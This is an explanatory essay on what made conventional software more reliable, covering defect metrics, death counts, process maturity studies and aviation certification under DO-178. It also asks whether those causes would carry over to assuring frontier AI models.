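# What made software more reliable, and whether the same causes exist for AI

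## How reliable software became, and how anyone knows

Software reliability is the probability that a program works without failure over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. It became a public worry in the late 1960s, when programs were growing faster than anyone's ability to check them. Histories of computing usually trace the phrase "software crisis" to a 1968 NATO conference at Garmisch, Germany. Through the 1970s, many computer scientists expected unreliable components to limit the size of programs, and expected computers in aircraft, hospitals and power stations to cause disasters. Some of them set out to prove programs correct mathematically. Industry mostly ignored the proofs, programs kept growing, and the disasters did not come on the predicted scale. People still disagree about why, and the answer now matters for artificial intelligence too, because whatever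 made software reliable may or may not apply to the most capable AI models.

The best-known statement of the puzzle comes from Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who helped to found the study of program proof. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) roughly estimated that professionally written programs reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines, any of which could in principle upset the whole system. At that rate, ten million lines would contain 10,000 to 100,000 errors. Telephone exchanges already ran on tens of millions of lines, and engineers updated these systems thousands of times a year, yet the telephones worked. Hoare also reported a count by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in which software errors explained only ten or so of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Most of those ten came from a couple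 of cases of miscalculated radiation doses in cancer treatment.

Hoare credited software's reliability to strict management review, testing that exposed weaknesses in a team's methods, debugging of the errors users ran into, deliberate over-engineering, and a programming methodology that grew out of academic research. Proof had played only a small direct part, though Hoare argued that research on proof had produced concepts working programmers now use every day, such as strict data types.

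According to a Korean summary (2018), MacKenzie's *Computer-related accidental death* (1994) ends with a different suggestion, that beliefs about computer safety can be self-negating prophecies, because people who think computers are dangerous can make them safer, while people who think they are safe can make them dangerous. If so, the warnings of the 1970s were among the causes of the good record. The idea is hard to test, but it fits the over-engineering that Hoare describes.

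### Defects, failures and severity

A defect is a flaw in a program's requirements, design or code that can make it do the wrong thing. Programmers also call it a fault or a bug, although many people use "bug" only for mistakes in the code, which makes a big difference when counting the deaths that bugs cause. A failure occurs when the running program does the wrong thing. One defect may cause thousands of failures, or none if nobody supplies the input that triggers it. Severity is how much harm a failure does.

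Suppose two programs have 10,000 lines each. Program A has 40 defects, each causing a failure once in a million runs. Program B has 2 defects, each causing a failure once in a thousand runs. In a million runs, A fails about 40 times and B about 2,000 times, so A has twenty times as many defects but fails one-fiftieth as often. Reliability is the chance of completing a given number of runs without a failure. Over 100 runs, it is (1 − 0.00004)^100, or 99.6 per cent, for A and (1 − 0.002)^100, or 82 per cent, for B. Removing 20 of A's defects would halve its defect density (the number of known defects divided by the size of the program) but raise its reliability by only 0.2 percentage points. Removing one of B's defects would raise its reliability to 90 per cent. The severity of failures also matters. A hospital may be safer with B if B's failures misprint a date and one of A's doubles a dose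 of radiation.

Reliability also depends on where the program runs. The builders of the Ariane 5 rocket reused a software component from Ariane 4. On the new rocket, a value for horizontal velocity overflowed, and the overflow destroyed the vehicle. Ariane 5 did not need the function the component was performing. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a US National Research Council committee, cites the case as an example of software that encountered conditions its specification did not cover, and argues that a program can be dependable only within a particular system and setting.

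### The measures and their faults

Nobody has a direct measure of how reliable software in general has become. Researchers use stand-ins, and the easiest to collect is defect density. *Defect Patterns and Structural Properties in a Mature Well-Specified Software System* (Hopkins and Hatton, 2008) draws on unusually good data from the NAG library, a widely used collection of numerical routines with thirty years of carefully kept repair records. Hopkins and Hatton found 4.9 defects per thousand lines in the library's 266,123 executable lines. They consider that good for software of its generation, and vague requirements caused little trouble because the routines implement published mathematics. Even so, 4.9 is in the middle of Hoare's range for professional programs of every kind.

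Hopkins and Hatton had no record of how much each routine had been used, and they warn that defects in a little-used component may not have had time to appear. Defect density also varies with how programmers divide their code. In smoothed data, the number of defects *d* in a component of *x* lines grew roughly as *x* log *x*, so the density *d*/*x* grew roughly as log *x*. A component of 1,000 lines would then have about one and a half times the density of a component of 100 lines, even if both were written with equal care.

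Defect density can rise even as software becomes more reliable. *Long Term Trends in Software Development*, from QSM, a firm that sells project-estimation tools, covers more than 10,000 business systems completed since 1980. Projects finished after 2000 had a higher density of defects found before release than earlier ones, but the median time between defects in a new system's first month of use rose from 3.5 days in the 1980s to 5.4 days in the last decade. QSM infers that teams now catch more defects before customers do.

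That is plausible, but the sample is selective, since only 44 per cent of the projects in QSM's full database report defects. The projects also shrank: the median release now contains about 75 per cent less new and modified code. If defects reached users in proportion to new code, a release a quarter of the size should run about four times as long between defects, or 14 days. This estimate is crude, because modern releases also include a lot of reused code and may have more users. Still, it means the 5.4-day figure doesn't prove that programmers leave fewer defects per line.

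Another common measure is defect removal efficiency, the share of known defects that a team removes before release. In *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, Jones (2011) gives the example of a product in which developers find 90 defects and customers report 10 more in the first 90 days, for an efficiency of 90 per cent. Capers Jones, a consultant who had worked on software quality at IBM in the 1970s, put the US average at about 85 per cent and the best projects above 99. The figure helps a manager judge whether reviews and tests are catching mistakes, but it is a much weaker measure of the product. A team that makes 1,000 mistakes and removes 990 scores 99 per cent and delivers 10 defects, while a team that makes 10 and removes 8 scores 80 per cent and delivers 2. The score also depends on the cut-off date. Jones notes that an industry benchmarking group stops counting after 30 days and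 therefore gets higher scores.

Jones's averages have drawn sharper criticism. In DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)*, the software tester Michael Bolton compared slides headed "U.S. Averages for Software Quality" from seven talks that Jones gave between 2000 and 2013, and found that every number was identical. Bolton also found that Jones had changed the meaning of the central quantity, "defect potential", between editions of his textbook, from the defects that developers and users had found to the "probable number" of defects. In the earlier edition, Jones had conceded that the data were "clearly biased" because very few companies track defects precisely enough.

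Bolton also describes a client that counted escaped defects for six months after each release. Its large corporate customers typically took eighteen months to two years to install a release everywhere, and most of the reports came in after the count had closed. Jones's averages may have been a fair estimate for some firms at some date, but they are no evidence about a trend, because they never change.

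Crashes come closer to what users care about. They are visible failures, and a crash rate counts them per unit of time, as a measure of reliability should. But the rate misses a program that prints the wrong total and keeps running, and Hoare thought a subtly misleading result was worse than a spectacularly wrong one. Good engineering can also hide crashes. Some of the real-time systems Hoare describes restart so quickly that hardly anyone notices except by reading the system log. Users' expectations shift too. Many Windows users came to accept restarting their computers daily or even hourly, according to the software engineering blog Shape of Code, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence of reliability. Hoare cites operating systems as a success, but his evidence is millions of satisfied customers, and he gives no crash rates from any period.

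Security is usually measured by counting vulnerabilities, which are defects that an attacker can exploit. The National Research Council committee reported a rare before-and-after comparison, in which Microsoft's Windows Server 2003 had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities in the field that Windows 2000 had. A committee member had taken part in the work at Microsoft, so the account is well informed but not fully independent. Vulnerability counts also depend on how hard people look. A popular product attracts more attackers and researchers, and a new search technique can raise the count without any change to the code.

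Outage counts reflect losses to customers, but they give every outage the same weight. In September 2004 a countdown timer reached zero in the software of an air traffic control centre at Palmdale, California, and controllers lost voice contact with aircraft over a wide area. The backup system failed within a minute of starting. The outage disrupted about 800 flights, and on at least five occasions aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. According to the National Research Council committee, only onboard collision-avoidance equipment prevented crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration knew about the defect and had ordered a restart every 30 days until a permanent fix arrived, but nobody had carried out the order. This event adds one to a count of outages and nothing to a count of deaths. The committee also noted that automation tends to make failures rarer and more severe, so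 the number of outages can fall while the harm grows.

### Counting the dead

Hoare's argument rests mainly on MacKenzie's death count, but published versions of that count differ. According to *Some Interdisciplinary Observations* (2008), MacKenzie traced just over 1,100 deaths up to 1994 and attributed three per cent of them, or about 33, to program bugs. Hoare gives ten or so out of several thousand. A single event could explain most of the difference in the number of software deaths. In February 1991, a software error kept an American Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Without those deaths, the 2008 paper's figure would fall from about 33 to about 5. According to the Korean summary, MacKenzie admitted that the data were insufficient.

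On either version, coding errors killed few people, but programs can be wrong in other ways. The National Research Council committee thought that by far the largest class of problems came from mistakes in working out what the software should do, followed by poor design for human users. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson goes further in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, tracing "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements. If flawed requirements count as defects, the share of deaths due to software must rise above three per cent, possibly far above.

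The number of deaths attributed to software depends heavily on which cause is chosen for each accident. In Panama in 2001, a radiotherapy program accepted invalid data without a warning, and cancer patients received overdoses. The therapists who had entered the data later stood trial for criminal negligence. A table in the trade publication eWeek lists five deaths from that accident. It also lists 225 from the 1997 crash of a Korean airliner, where software problems had impaired a radar system that could have prevented it, and 159 from the 1995 crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, for which a jury held the maker of the flight-management system 17 per cent responsible. Those two crashes account for 384 deaths, more than ten times the 33 that MacKenzie's three per cent implies.

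Other deaths may be missing from the tables. A 1986 government study of more than 1,000 medical device failures found that hospitals and makers had reported only 1 per cent of them to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. Shape of Code adds that faulty behaviour in software is often very hard to reproduce, so investigators may be unable to prove that it was the cause.

People also prevent deaths that software failures would otherwise cause. Surfing Complexity's *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020) objects that Hoare ignores the human operators of aircraft, hospitals and power plants, and uses the word "operator" only in the phrase "operator error". For example, a software failure cut one Chicago hospital off from all its medication records for almost a day, and the staff rebuilt them by collecting paper records from the nurses' stations and typing everything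 in again. No patient was harmed. A low death count may therefore be partly due to nurses, pilots and controllers, as well as programmers. Even an exact count would not give a failure rate without the number of hours or uses it covers.

The National Research Council committee set out to advise on how to make software dependable, but found "a pervasive lack of evidence" on nearly everything it needed to know, including how often software fails and how badly, which development methods work, and what certification achieves. It could not say whether dependability was getting better or worse. Evidence is scarce partly because a program that has failed usually looks exactly as it did before, whereas a broken bridge leaves fractured steel for investigators to examine. Often only the manufacturer has the design documents, logs and expertise to work out what happened, and it may have reasons to keep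 quiet. Given the lack of evidence, the committee mostly declined to endorse or criticise particular methods.

### Where the gains are well supported

Aircraft have the strongest record. By 2007 investigators had implicated avionics software in only a handful of incidents, and the committee called the record excellent. This is evidence of high reliability more than of improvement, because airliners carried no software before the 1970s and so had no bad early record to improve on. There were also close calls. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 out of Perth gave its pilot contradictory warnings that it was flying too fast and about to stall, then climbed 2,000 feet while the pilot was trying to descend. The pilot landed safely. An accelerometer had failed earlier, and the unit that used it had stored the fault in memory but, because of a software flaw, did not recheck the device after a power cycle.

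Telephone exchange software has operated continuously at tens of millions of lines while being constantly updated, an achievement that the pessimists of the 1970s would not have predicted. Hoare also says that this software "dramatically improved" the reliability of telecommunications, but he gives no figures. A decade later, the committee saw lower costs and far more bandwidth in mobile networks and the internet, but no matching improvement in robustness.

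For operating systems the evidence is narrower, and the strongest figure is the halving of critical vulnerabilities between two versions of Windows. For business systems, QSM found an extra two days between defects, though smaller releases may explain this. For consumer products there is almost no evidence beyond everyday experience. Most people can use a phone or a laptop all day without serious trouble, which is some evidence of reliability, but there is no baseline to compare it with. The committee's example from this area is a failure: in 2005 Toyota traced stalling and shutdowns at high speed in its Prius cars to a software flaw that affected 23,900 vehicles.

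Medical devices showed no visible gain in reliability. Between 1990 and 2000, firmware problems led to safety recalls of more than 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, 41 per cent of all such devices recalled, and these recalls were becoming more frequent. An FDA study of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 attributed 242 to faulty software, and found that almost 80 per cent of those stemmed from defects introduced during maintenance. Devices were taking on more software over those years, so the figures do not prove that the software was getting worse. Security was poor across the industry, and new vulnerabilities were appearing daily when the committee wrote.

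A modest version of Hoare's claim still holds. In some important uses, programs grew enormously while failures per use stayed tolerable, even though defects per thousand lines may have changed little. This is the gain that a theory of software reliability has to explain.

### Frontier models and the seven proposed drivers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that determines how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Programmers write the training code, which can have ordinary defects, but an algorithm sets the numbers. It starts from more or less random values and adjusts them in small steps so that the model gets better at predicting a huge body of text and other data. Later rounds of training adjust them again to favour responses that people or automatic graders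 score highly. When a conventional program gives a wrong answer, an engineer can usually find the responsible lines and change them. A model has no such lines, so its developer usually has to train it further, change its instructions or put a filter around it, without knowing for certain what else will change.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify trusting a system before and during its use. For software, the National Research Council committee wanted an explicit claim about what the system will do and in what setting, evidence for that claim, and people expert enough to produce and judge that evidence. Assurance of a frontier model draws on tests of its abilities, especially dangerous ones, and on deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Researchers also study what the numbers inside the network represent, and developers monitor the model once people are using it.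 A written case connects these findings to a claim about risk. How far such a case can justify relying on a model as people rely on a tested and repaired program depends partly on what made software reliable.

Writers have proposed seven causes, and several may have worked together. Disciplined development means that firms learned to plan, review and measure their own work, so they introduced fewer defects and released fewer to customers. Certification standards let an outside authority keep a product out of use until its maker had shown that it met set rules. Better tools and programming languages made some kinds of error impossible or caught them automatically. Repair in use means that suppliers issued updates to fix the failures customers reported, while safety margins limited the damage in the meantime. Liability is the threat that a court will make the producer of defective software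 pay for the harm it does. Insurers can add pressure by charging careless customers more or refusing to cover them. Market concentration left a few large suppliers with the money to invest in quality and a few large buyers with the power to demand it.

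## Disciplined development inside the firm

The case for disciplined development starts with the expense of correcting mistakes late. A designer can fix a mistake on paper in minutes. If the mistake reaches the code, someone has to change the code, rerun the tests and perhaps send a correction to every customer. Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), estimated from work at IBM that early rework costs 10 to 100 times less than rework in the last half of a project. For small, non-critical systems the ratio may be nearer five to one, but even then a firm that finds its mistakes early can fix more of them on the same budget.

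Good programmers may work this way without being told to. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) argues that firms that rely on such people lose the ability to work this way when those people leave, and often drop reviews and tests once a project runs late. On this view, management explains Hoare's puzzle. Programs outgrew what any one person could understand, but they stayed usable because firms had procedures for dividing the work, checking it and learning from mistakes. These procedures can also catch a wrong requirement or a bad design that a compiler would miss.

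### Inspections, defect logs and maturity levels

An inspection is a formal meeting at which a small team reads a design or code to find errors. Fagan recommended four people: the designer, the programmer, a tester and a moderator, who should preferably come from another project. Each person first studies the material alone. At a design inspection, the programmer then explains in their own words how they will implement the design, covering every branch of the logic, while the others look for errors. The team does not stop to work out solutions. The moderator records the type and severity of each error, and later checks that the author has corrected it. If the corrections change more than 5 per cent of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Sessions last no more than two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that.

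In Fagan's main study, later testing found 38 per cent fewer errors per thousand lines in an inspected part of an operating system than in a sample that had gone through less formal walk-throughs. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-statement program caught 82 per cent of all the errors found. Tests caught the rest, and no more appeared in six months of use. The program took 46.5 programmer-days, including the inspection meetings, against an automated estimate of 62. However, only two programmers wrote it, and the size of the saving depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

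Inspections may help most before anyone writes code. *An analysis of defect densities found during software inspections* covers 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Defect density was highest in requirements documents and fell exponentially as the work approached coding. Ordinary tests are poor at catching requirements defects because a program can pass every test derived from a mistaken requirement.

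A defect log lets the next team use these findings. Staff record what kind of defect they found, how serious it was, and where it came from. If many serious defects come from misunderstandings between two teams, a manager can change how those teams agree on a design. Fagan had inspectors study a ranked list of recent error types before each meeting. With logs, firms could also hold managers to a target. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 17*, Humphrey, who oversaw software quality measurement at IBM, discusses a corporate rule that each new product must be of higher quality than its predecessor.

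In 1986 Humphrey took these ideas to the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the US Department of Defense. The government wanted a way to judge its software contractors, so the institute developed what became the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). The CMM grades how a firm works on a scale of five levels, but it sets no limit on how often the firm's products may fail.

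A level 1 firm improvises, and its results depend on who is on the team. At level 2, managers plan and track each project using experience with similar ones, and they control changes to the requirements so that programmers do not build from an outdated version. A level 3 firm has a standard documented process that each project adapts, with training and peer reviews such as inspections. At level 4, the firm also measures quality and productivity across projects and acts when the measurements leave their expected range. At level 5, teams trace defects to their causes and change the process to prevent similar ones. Paulk and colleagues warned that moving from level 1 to level 2 could take several years, and each later step about two.

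### The NASA Software Engineering Laboratory

The longest trial of a measured development process took place at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. In 1976 Goddard and the University of Maryland set up the Software Engineering Laboratory to study the ground software that supports satellites, and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation joined two years later. The same organisation repeatedly built similar systems, so researchers could compare them. *Lessons learned from 25 years of process improvement* (Basili, McGarry and colleagues) adds that the head of software development also ran the laboratory, so developers filled in the forms it used to collect data. Researchers often tried a new technique with university students, then on a small NASA project, and made it standard only if it worked there.

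Collecting the data cost about 5 per cent of development spending at first and later 1 or 2 per cent. Collection and analysis together stayed near 10 per cent. The rate of defects found during development fell by 75 per cent between 1987 and 1991 and by a further 37 per cent by 1995, to about a sixth of the 1987 rate. *The Improvement Cycle*, another account of the laboratory, gives a similar overall reduction of 85 per cent. Development costs fell by 55 and then 42 per cent over the same two periods, although the systems were doing more.

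Basili explains in *Learning Through Application* that each of these comparisons uses three-year averages, so one unusual project could not have produced the gains. But he concedes that there was no control group and the gains might have happened anyway. Defects found during development are not failures in use, and a lower count could in principle mean weaker testing. Reuse is another possible cause, because code that earlier missions debugged should bring in fewer new defects. Reuse improved by 300 per cent in the years when defects fell most. From 1991 to 1995, however, it improved by only 8 per cent and defects still fell by more than a third, so reuse is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

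In 1994 the laboratory won the IEEE Computer Society's first award for software process achievement, but in the same year it stopped sharing management with the developers. NASA then moved towards outside contractors and off-the-shelf components under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". A reorganisation in 1997 let each project manager choose how to work. The old baselines did not fit the new mixture of projects, and managers would not pay for new ones. The laboratory faded away in late 2001. A rise in defects after 1997 would have been good evidence that the laboratory's methods had worked, but Basili and colleagues give no defect rates after 1995.

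### Severe defects in one large system

*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter) had better controls. It followed one supplier for about twenty years as the supplier built an inventory management system of 7.7 million lines for a major customer. The supplier rose from CMM level 1 to level 5, with a one-year relapse from level 3 to level 2. The data cover 7,545 defects, of which developers and the customer found 6,190 before acceptance and users found 1,355 afterwards. Outside assessors set the maturity levels, and the supplier and customer checked each other's severity ratings. All the projects used the same programming language and none reused code, which rules out two of the most likely alternative explanations.

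Harter and colleagues called a defect severe if it crashed the program or caused a major function to fail. They then estimated how the chance that a given defect was severe changed with the maturity level, allowing for the size, complexity and clarity of each project. Their estimates of the severe share, in per cent, were:

| Kind of project | Development, level 1 | Development, level 5 | After acceptance, level 1 | After acceptance, level 5 |
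|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 68.85 | 44.26 | 81.24 | 20.03 |
| Small | 58.10 | 61.27 | 78.69 | 33.23 |
| Complex | 65.84 | 45.38 | 82.99 | 17.39 |
| Simple | 61.33 | 60.19 | 76.69 | 36.87 |
| Clear requirements | 64.00 | 46.62 | 77.84 | 23.63 |
| Ambiguous requirements | 63.21 | 58.98 | 82.01 | 28.92 |

During development, process made a big difference on large and complex projects and almost none on small or simple ones. We would expect this if process mainly helps by coordinating many people. After acceptance, the share of defects that were severe fell steeply on every kind of project.

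These figures are shares, however, and don't directly measure the number of severe defects. Suppose a level 1 project has 69 severe defects and 31 minor ones. If more careful record-keeping at level 5 turns up another 56 minor ones, the severe share falls from 69 to 44 per cent, even though the number of severe defects is unchanged. Harter and colleagues cite earlier research in which total defect rates fell as maturity rose. If the total fell here too, severe defects must have fallen faster, but we can't tell that from the shares alone.

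The percentages also come from a statistical model that adjusts for complexity. In the raw data, maturity and severity had almost no correlation for development defects (−0.009) and a weak one for defects found after acceptance (−0.15). The adjustment is reasonable, because the supplier's work became more complex as its process matured, but the development result depends heavily on it. The evidence is also weaker than the count of 7,545 defects suggests, because maturity varied by project and the averages imply only about 70 projects, all at one company that moved up the maturity levels once.

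At Hewlett-Packard, by contrast, the share of defects that were severe seems to have risen. In Harrington's *Tenfold Improvement*, the company's former president John Young recalls asking in 1979 for a tenfold cut in product failure rates by the end of the 1980s. Its software programme set a similar five-year target for both the density of defects after release and the number of critical and serious defects. Harter and colleagues report that after nine years defect density had fallen sixfold, but serious defects only 2.5-fold.

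If both figures refer to the same amount of code, the serious share rose by a factor of 2.4. For example, a product might go from 600 defects, 100 of them serious, to 100 defects, 40 of them serious. Customers would be much better off, even though the share that Harter and colleagues measured would have risen from 17 to 40 per cent. Hewlett-Packard's result also supports an old worry that process improvement removes the easy defects first.

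### Other explanations for the gains

Studies of single firms cannot show what happens in a typical one. Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues (1994), in *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement*, asked 20 early adopters of the CMM for data and could use results from 13. Five of these gave figures for defect reports after release, which fell by between 10 and 94 per cent a year, with a median of 39 per cent. One firm sustained the 39 per cent annual fall for nine years, which would leave defect reports at about 1 per cent of their original rate.

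The two largest reductions happened within eighteen months, but they are less impressive than they look. One firm started with a high defect rate. The other had shipped a major release near the start of the period and afterwards wrote much less new code that could contain defects.

The sample was also favourable to the CMM. Herbsleb and colleagues worked at the institute that had created it, and they acknowledge that all the participants had good experiences and supplied data from their successful divisions. They present the results as a guide to what is possible. During the same period the firms were changing staff, gaining experience and bringing in new technology, any of which could have reduced defects. In some cases process and technology cannot be separated, because a firm could not have reused code on a large scale without first changing how it worked.

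A harder problem for the CMM is that it came too late and reached too few firms to explain most of the gain. Telephone exchanges and other large systems were already working well when it was new. By the end of 1993, only about 260 organisations had reported a first assessment to the institute, though other assessments went unreported. *The Changing Rules of CM* (2001), in the trade magazine Application Development Trends, noted that technology managers who had once boasted of their CMM levels no longer mentioned them, and that new adoptions were hard to find. That is the magazine's impression, and a successor model appeared the next year. Reviews and defect logs are better candidates because firms were using them earlier.

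Evidence on code review is easier to interpret, because it concerns one practice. Bull HN, the US subsidiary of a French computer group, started inspections at its Phoenix site in 1990. Herbsleb and colleagues describe a team there that skipped inspecting some rewritten code. Finding and fixing each defect in testing took about four times as long as it had with inspections on past projects, so the team went back and inspected the code.

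Bull also began inspecting repairs to its software, and the number of faulty repairs fell by half, even though only about 13 per cent of the inspections found a defect. Programmers may take more care when they know a colleague will read their work, though other improvements at the site may have contributed to the fall. Defect reports from customers fell more slowly, by 7 to 10 per cent a year.

A later quality programme at Avaya, a telecommunications company, used a measure closer to reliability, based on trouble reports from newly installed systems. According to *Customer Quality Improvement of Software Systems*, 77 per cent of tracked projects met the company's standard in 2013, up from 30 per cent in 2011. Customers probably noticed the difference, but two years of data from one company cannot show how much of the improvement was due to process.

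Disciplined process probably reduced defects in firms that kept it up, especially on large systems. The evidence that it did more than anything else is much weaker.

### What the gains depended on

These gains depended on conditions that many software projects lack and AI developers may lack too. A firm can learn from its last project only if the next one resembles it. Goddard's researchers found early on that published models from other organisations did not fit their work, and their own baselines became much less useful once NASA's projects grew more varied.

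The firm must also be able to count defects, which means agreeing on what a defect is. Harter's supplier and customer reviewed each report after acceptance to confirm that it described a defect and not a request for a new feature. They could do this because they had a contract and a written specification to check each report against.

Clear requirements mattered most while the software was still in development. Between levels 1 and 5, the share of development defects that were severe fell by 17 percentage points when requirements were clear, but by only 4 when they were ambiguous. After acceptance, the share fell by more than 50 points in both cases, so higher levels still helped when requirements were ambiguous. But an inspector compares a design with what the customer asked for, and if two inspectors read the request differently, they cannot settle which design is right by inspecting more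 carefully.

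## Certification standards and outside audit

A firm can abandon its own inspections at any time, and Paulk and colleagues warned that firms often do so when a project runs late. Certification by an outside authority takes that choice away, and because competitors face the same rules, a careful firm need not lose business to a careless one. People who credit certification with making software reliable usually point to airliner software, which has the strongest record of any software and some of the strictest rules.

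### How DO-178 works

The aviation industry's software standard, DO-178, first appeared in 1982. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the 1992 edition, DO-178B, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts as "a means, but not the only means" of getting software approved.

Before applying it, the manufacturer works out what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped, went wrong or acted when it should not. The worst outcome sets the software's level, and the level decides how many of 66 objectives the developer must meet:

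| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot fly on and land safely | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: safety margins shrink badly, or the crew can no longer cope | 1 in 10,000,000 | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 28 |
| E | None | No limit | None |

The objectives in DO-178 cover plans, requirements, reviews, tests and the control of changes. They state what a developer must achieve and mostly leave the method open. The developer must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, and people outside the development team must do some of the checks. Rushby's *Explaining Software Certification* reports that DO-178C, the 2012 edition of the standard, raised the number of objectives at Level A to 71.

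One Level A objective concerns how thoroughly tests exercise the code. Suppose a program opens a fuel valve only if a tank is low and a pump is running. The tests must include a case where both conditions hold and, for each condition, a case where it alone is false and the valve stays shut. The developer must derive the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code they cover. If the tests miss a branch, the requirements may have been too vague to prompt a test for it, or the branch may serve no requirement and could do something nobody intended. The rule catches these problems as well as ordinary programming mistakes.

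The FAA certifies whole aircraft and engines, never software alone, because many hazards arise when supposedly separate systems interact. It approves company employees as "designated engineering representatives", who do much of the checking. Rushby concedes that this may look like a conflict of interest. The argument for it is that these engineers know their own systems better than an outsider would, and that it gives the FAA more people to do the checking.

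### One failure in a billion hours

The one-in-a-billion target comes from the total hours a fleet flies. Under US guidance, a catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operating life of all aircraft of a type. Rushby supposes that 100 such aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 ways to lose the aircraft. Each must happen less than once in a billion hours to keep the expected number of losses in those 10 million hours below one.

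European guidance derives the same figure from past accident rates. The previous generation of airliners had a serious accident about once in a million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one in 10 million hours. Dividing that rate equally among 100 kinds of failure gives one accident in a billion hours for each kind.

The target applies to each kind of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole, and fleets have grown beyond the assumptions behind it. By about 2013 the Airbus A320 family had flown some 100 million hours. If those aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly as likely as the target allows, we would expect about ten disasters from system failures over those hours. Rushby reports no catastrophic software failures.

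What is odd is that none of the objectives measures a failure rate. They concern whether the code is correct, and a developer who needs a lower rate of failure simply meets more of them. Nobody could test for the rate directly, since by one calculation that would take 114,000 years. Rushby's explanation is that the extra checking raises the probability that the program is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. An imperfect program may also go a long time without failing, so

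P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

For software to reach a failure rate of one in a billion through correctness alone, the chance that it is imperfect would also have to be about one in a billion, and Rushby doubts that DO-178B achieves that. Judging from serious incidents, he estimates that recent aircraft software fails perhaps once in 10 million hours, or more often. Flight tests of the whole aircraft might plausibly hold the chance that imperfect software fails to one in a thousand, which would put the chance of imperfection at about one in 10,000.

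Even a much weaker standard could be enough if the number of flights grows slowly. Suppose Level A work gives a 99 per cent chance that a program has no catastrophic flaw. A new type may have only ten aircraft in service for its first six months, so if the program does have such a flaw, there are few flights in which it could cause a failure. Tests have probably already caught any flaw that would appear that soon. Each further period without a failure then supports the next increase in the fleet, so on this account certification works partly because airlines take years to buy aircraft.

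### The record after 2011

Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) confirmed this, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. Software has also saved many lives. Crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into terrain used to account for half of all aviation deaths, and systems that warn pilots of approaching ground have largely eliminated them.

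When aircraft software failed, the code had nearly always met its requirements. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London began to lose engine power because some of its fuel tanks had run low. Both of its fuel computers had reported faults. The system was designed to give control to the healthier computer, but it chose one that could no longer send commands. The backups stayed off because the system did not classify both computers as failed. The crew landed at Amsterdam.

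Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft's larger engines sat further forward than on earlier 737s and changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a textbook chapter on security engineering, says the critical design error was that MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although birds and ground crews often damage these sensors. After a false reading, pilots could have to pull with about 50 kilograms of force to keep the aircraft level. Boeing had not foreseen that MCAS might activate by mistake, did not describe the software in the pilots' manual and did not train pilots to switch it off.

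Better coding would not have helped with the 737 MAX, because Boeing's requirements for the software were wrong. DO-178 takes the requirements and the severity level from the manufacturer's safety analysis, so a mistake in that analysis carries over into the software and can reduce the amount of checking. Anderson also blames the regulator. After 1997 Boeing was the only US maker of large aircraft, and the FAA came to see its role as supporting the company and let Boeing's engineers take over much of the safety evaluation. The objection that manufacturers should not check their own work looks stronger after the 737 MAX than it did in 2011. As part of the remedy, the FAA itself now checks each 737 MAX after manufacture.

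In November 2025 Airbus recalled about 6,000 A320-family aircraft for a software change. The month before, a JetBlue flight had suddenly pitched down, injuring passengers but killing no one, and Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Most of the aircraft only had to go back to the previous version of the software, so an update that had passed certification seems to have made them more vulnerable.

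Neither case is a counterexample to the narrow claim that no passenger aircraft has crashed because its code departed from its requirements. But flawed requirements are defects too, and by that definition the 737 MAX crashes alone killed about ten times as many people as MacKenzie attributed to program bugs up to 1994.

### Whether the standard deserves the credit

Rushby gives several other reasons why aircraft software might be safe. Investigators examine every accident and incident impartially, and their findings shape later rules. Airliners are similar, and new generations come 10 or 20 years apart, so a slow committee can keep a standard up to date. Only a few companies build the systems, and most have long experience and a culture of safety. Boeing and Airbus traditionally supervised their suppliers closely. Rushby worried in 2011 that outsourcing was weakening some of these protections.

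Software could have a good safety record under a mediocre standard for other reasons. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway found little compelling evidence that standards for safety-critical software work, and little agreement on what "work" would mean. Firms that follow a standard may build safe software because their engineers are careful, and careful engineers would also follow the standard. At a workshop the researchers held in 2014, several participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

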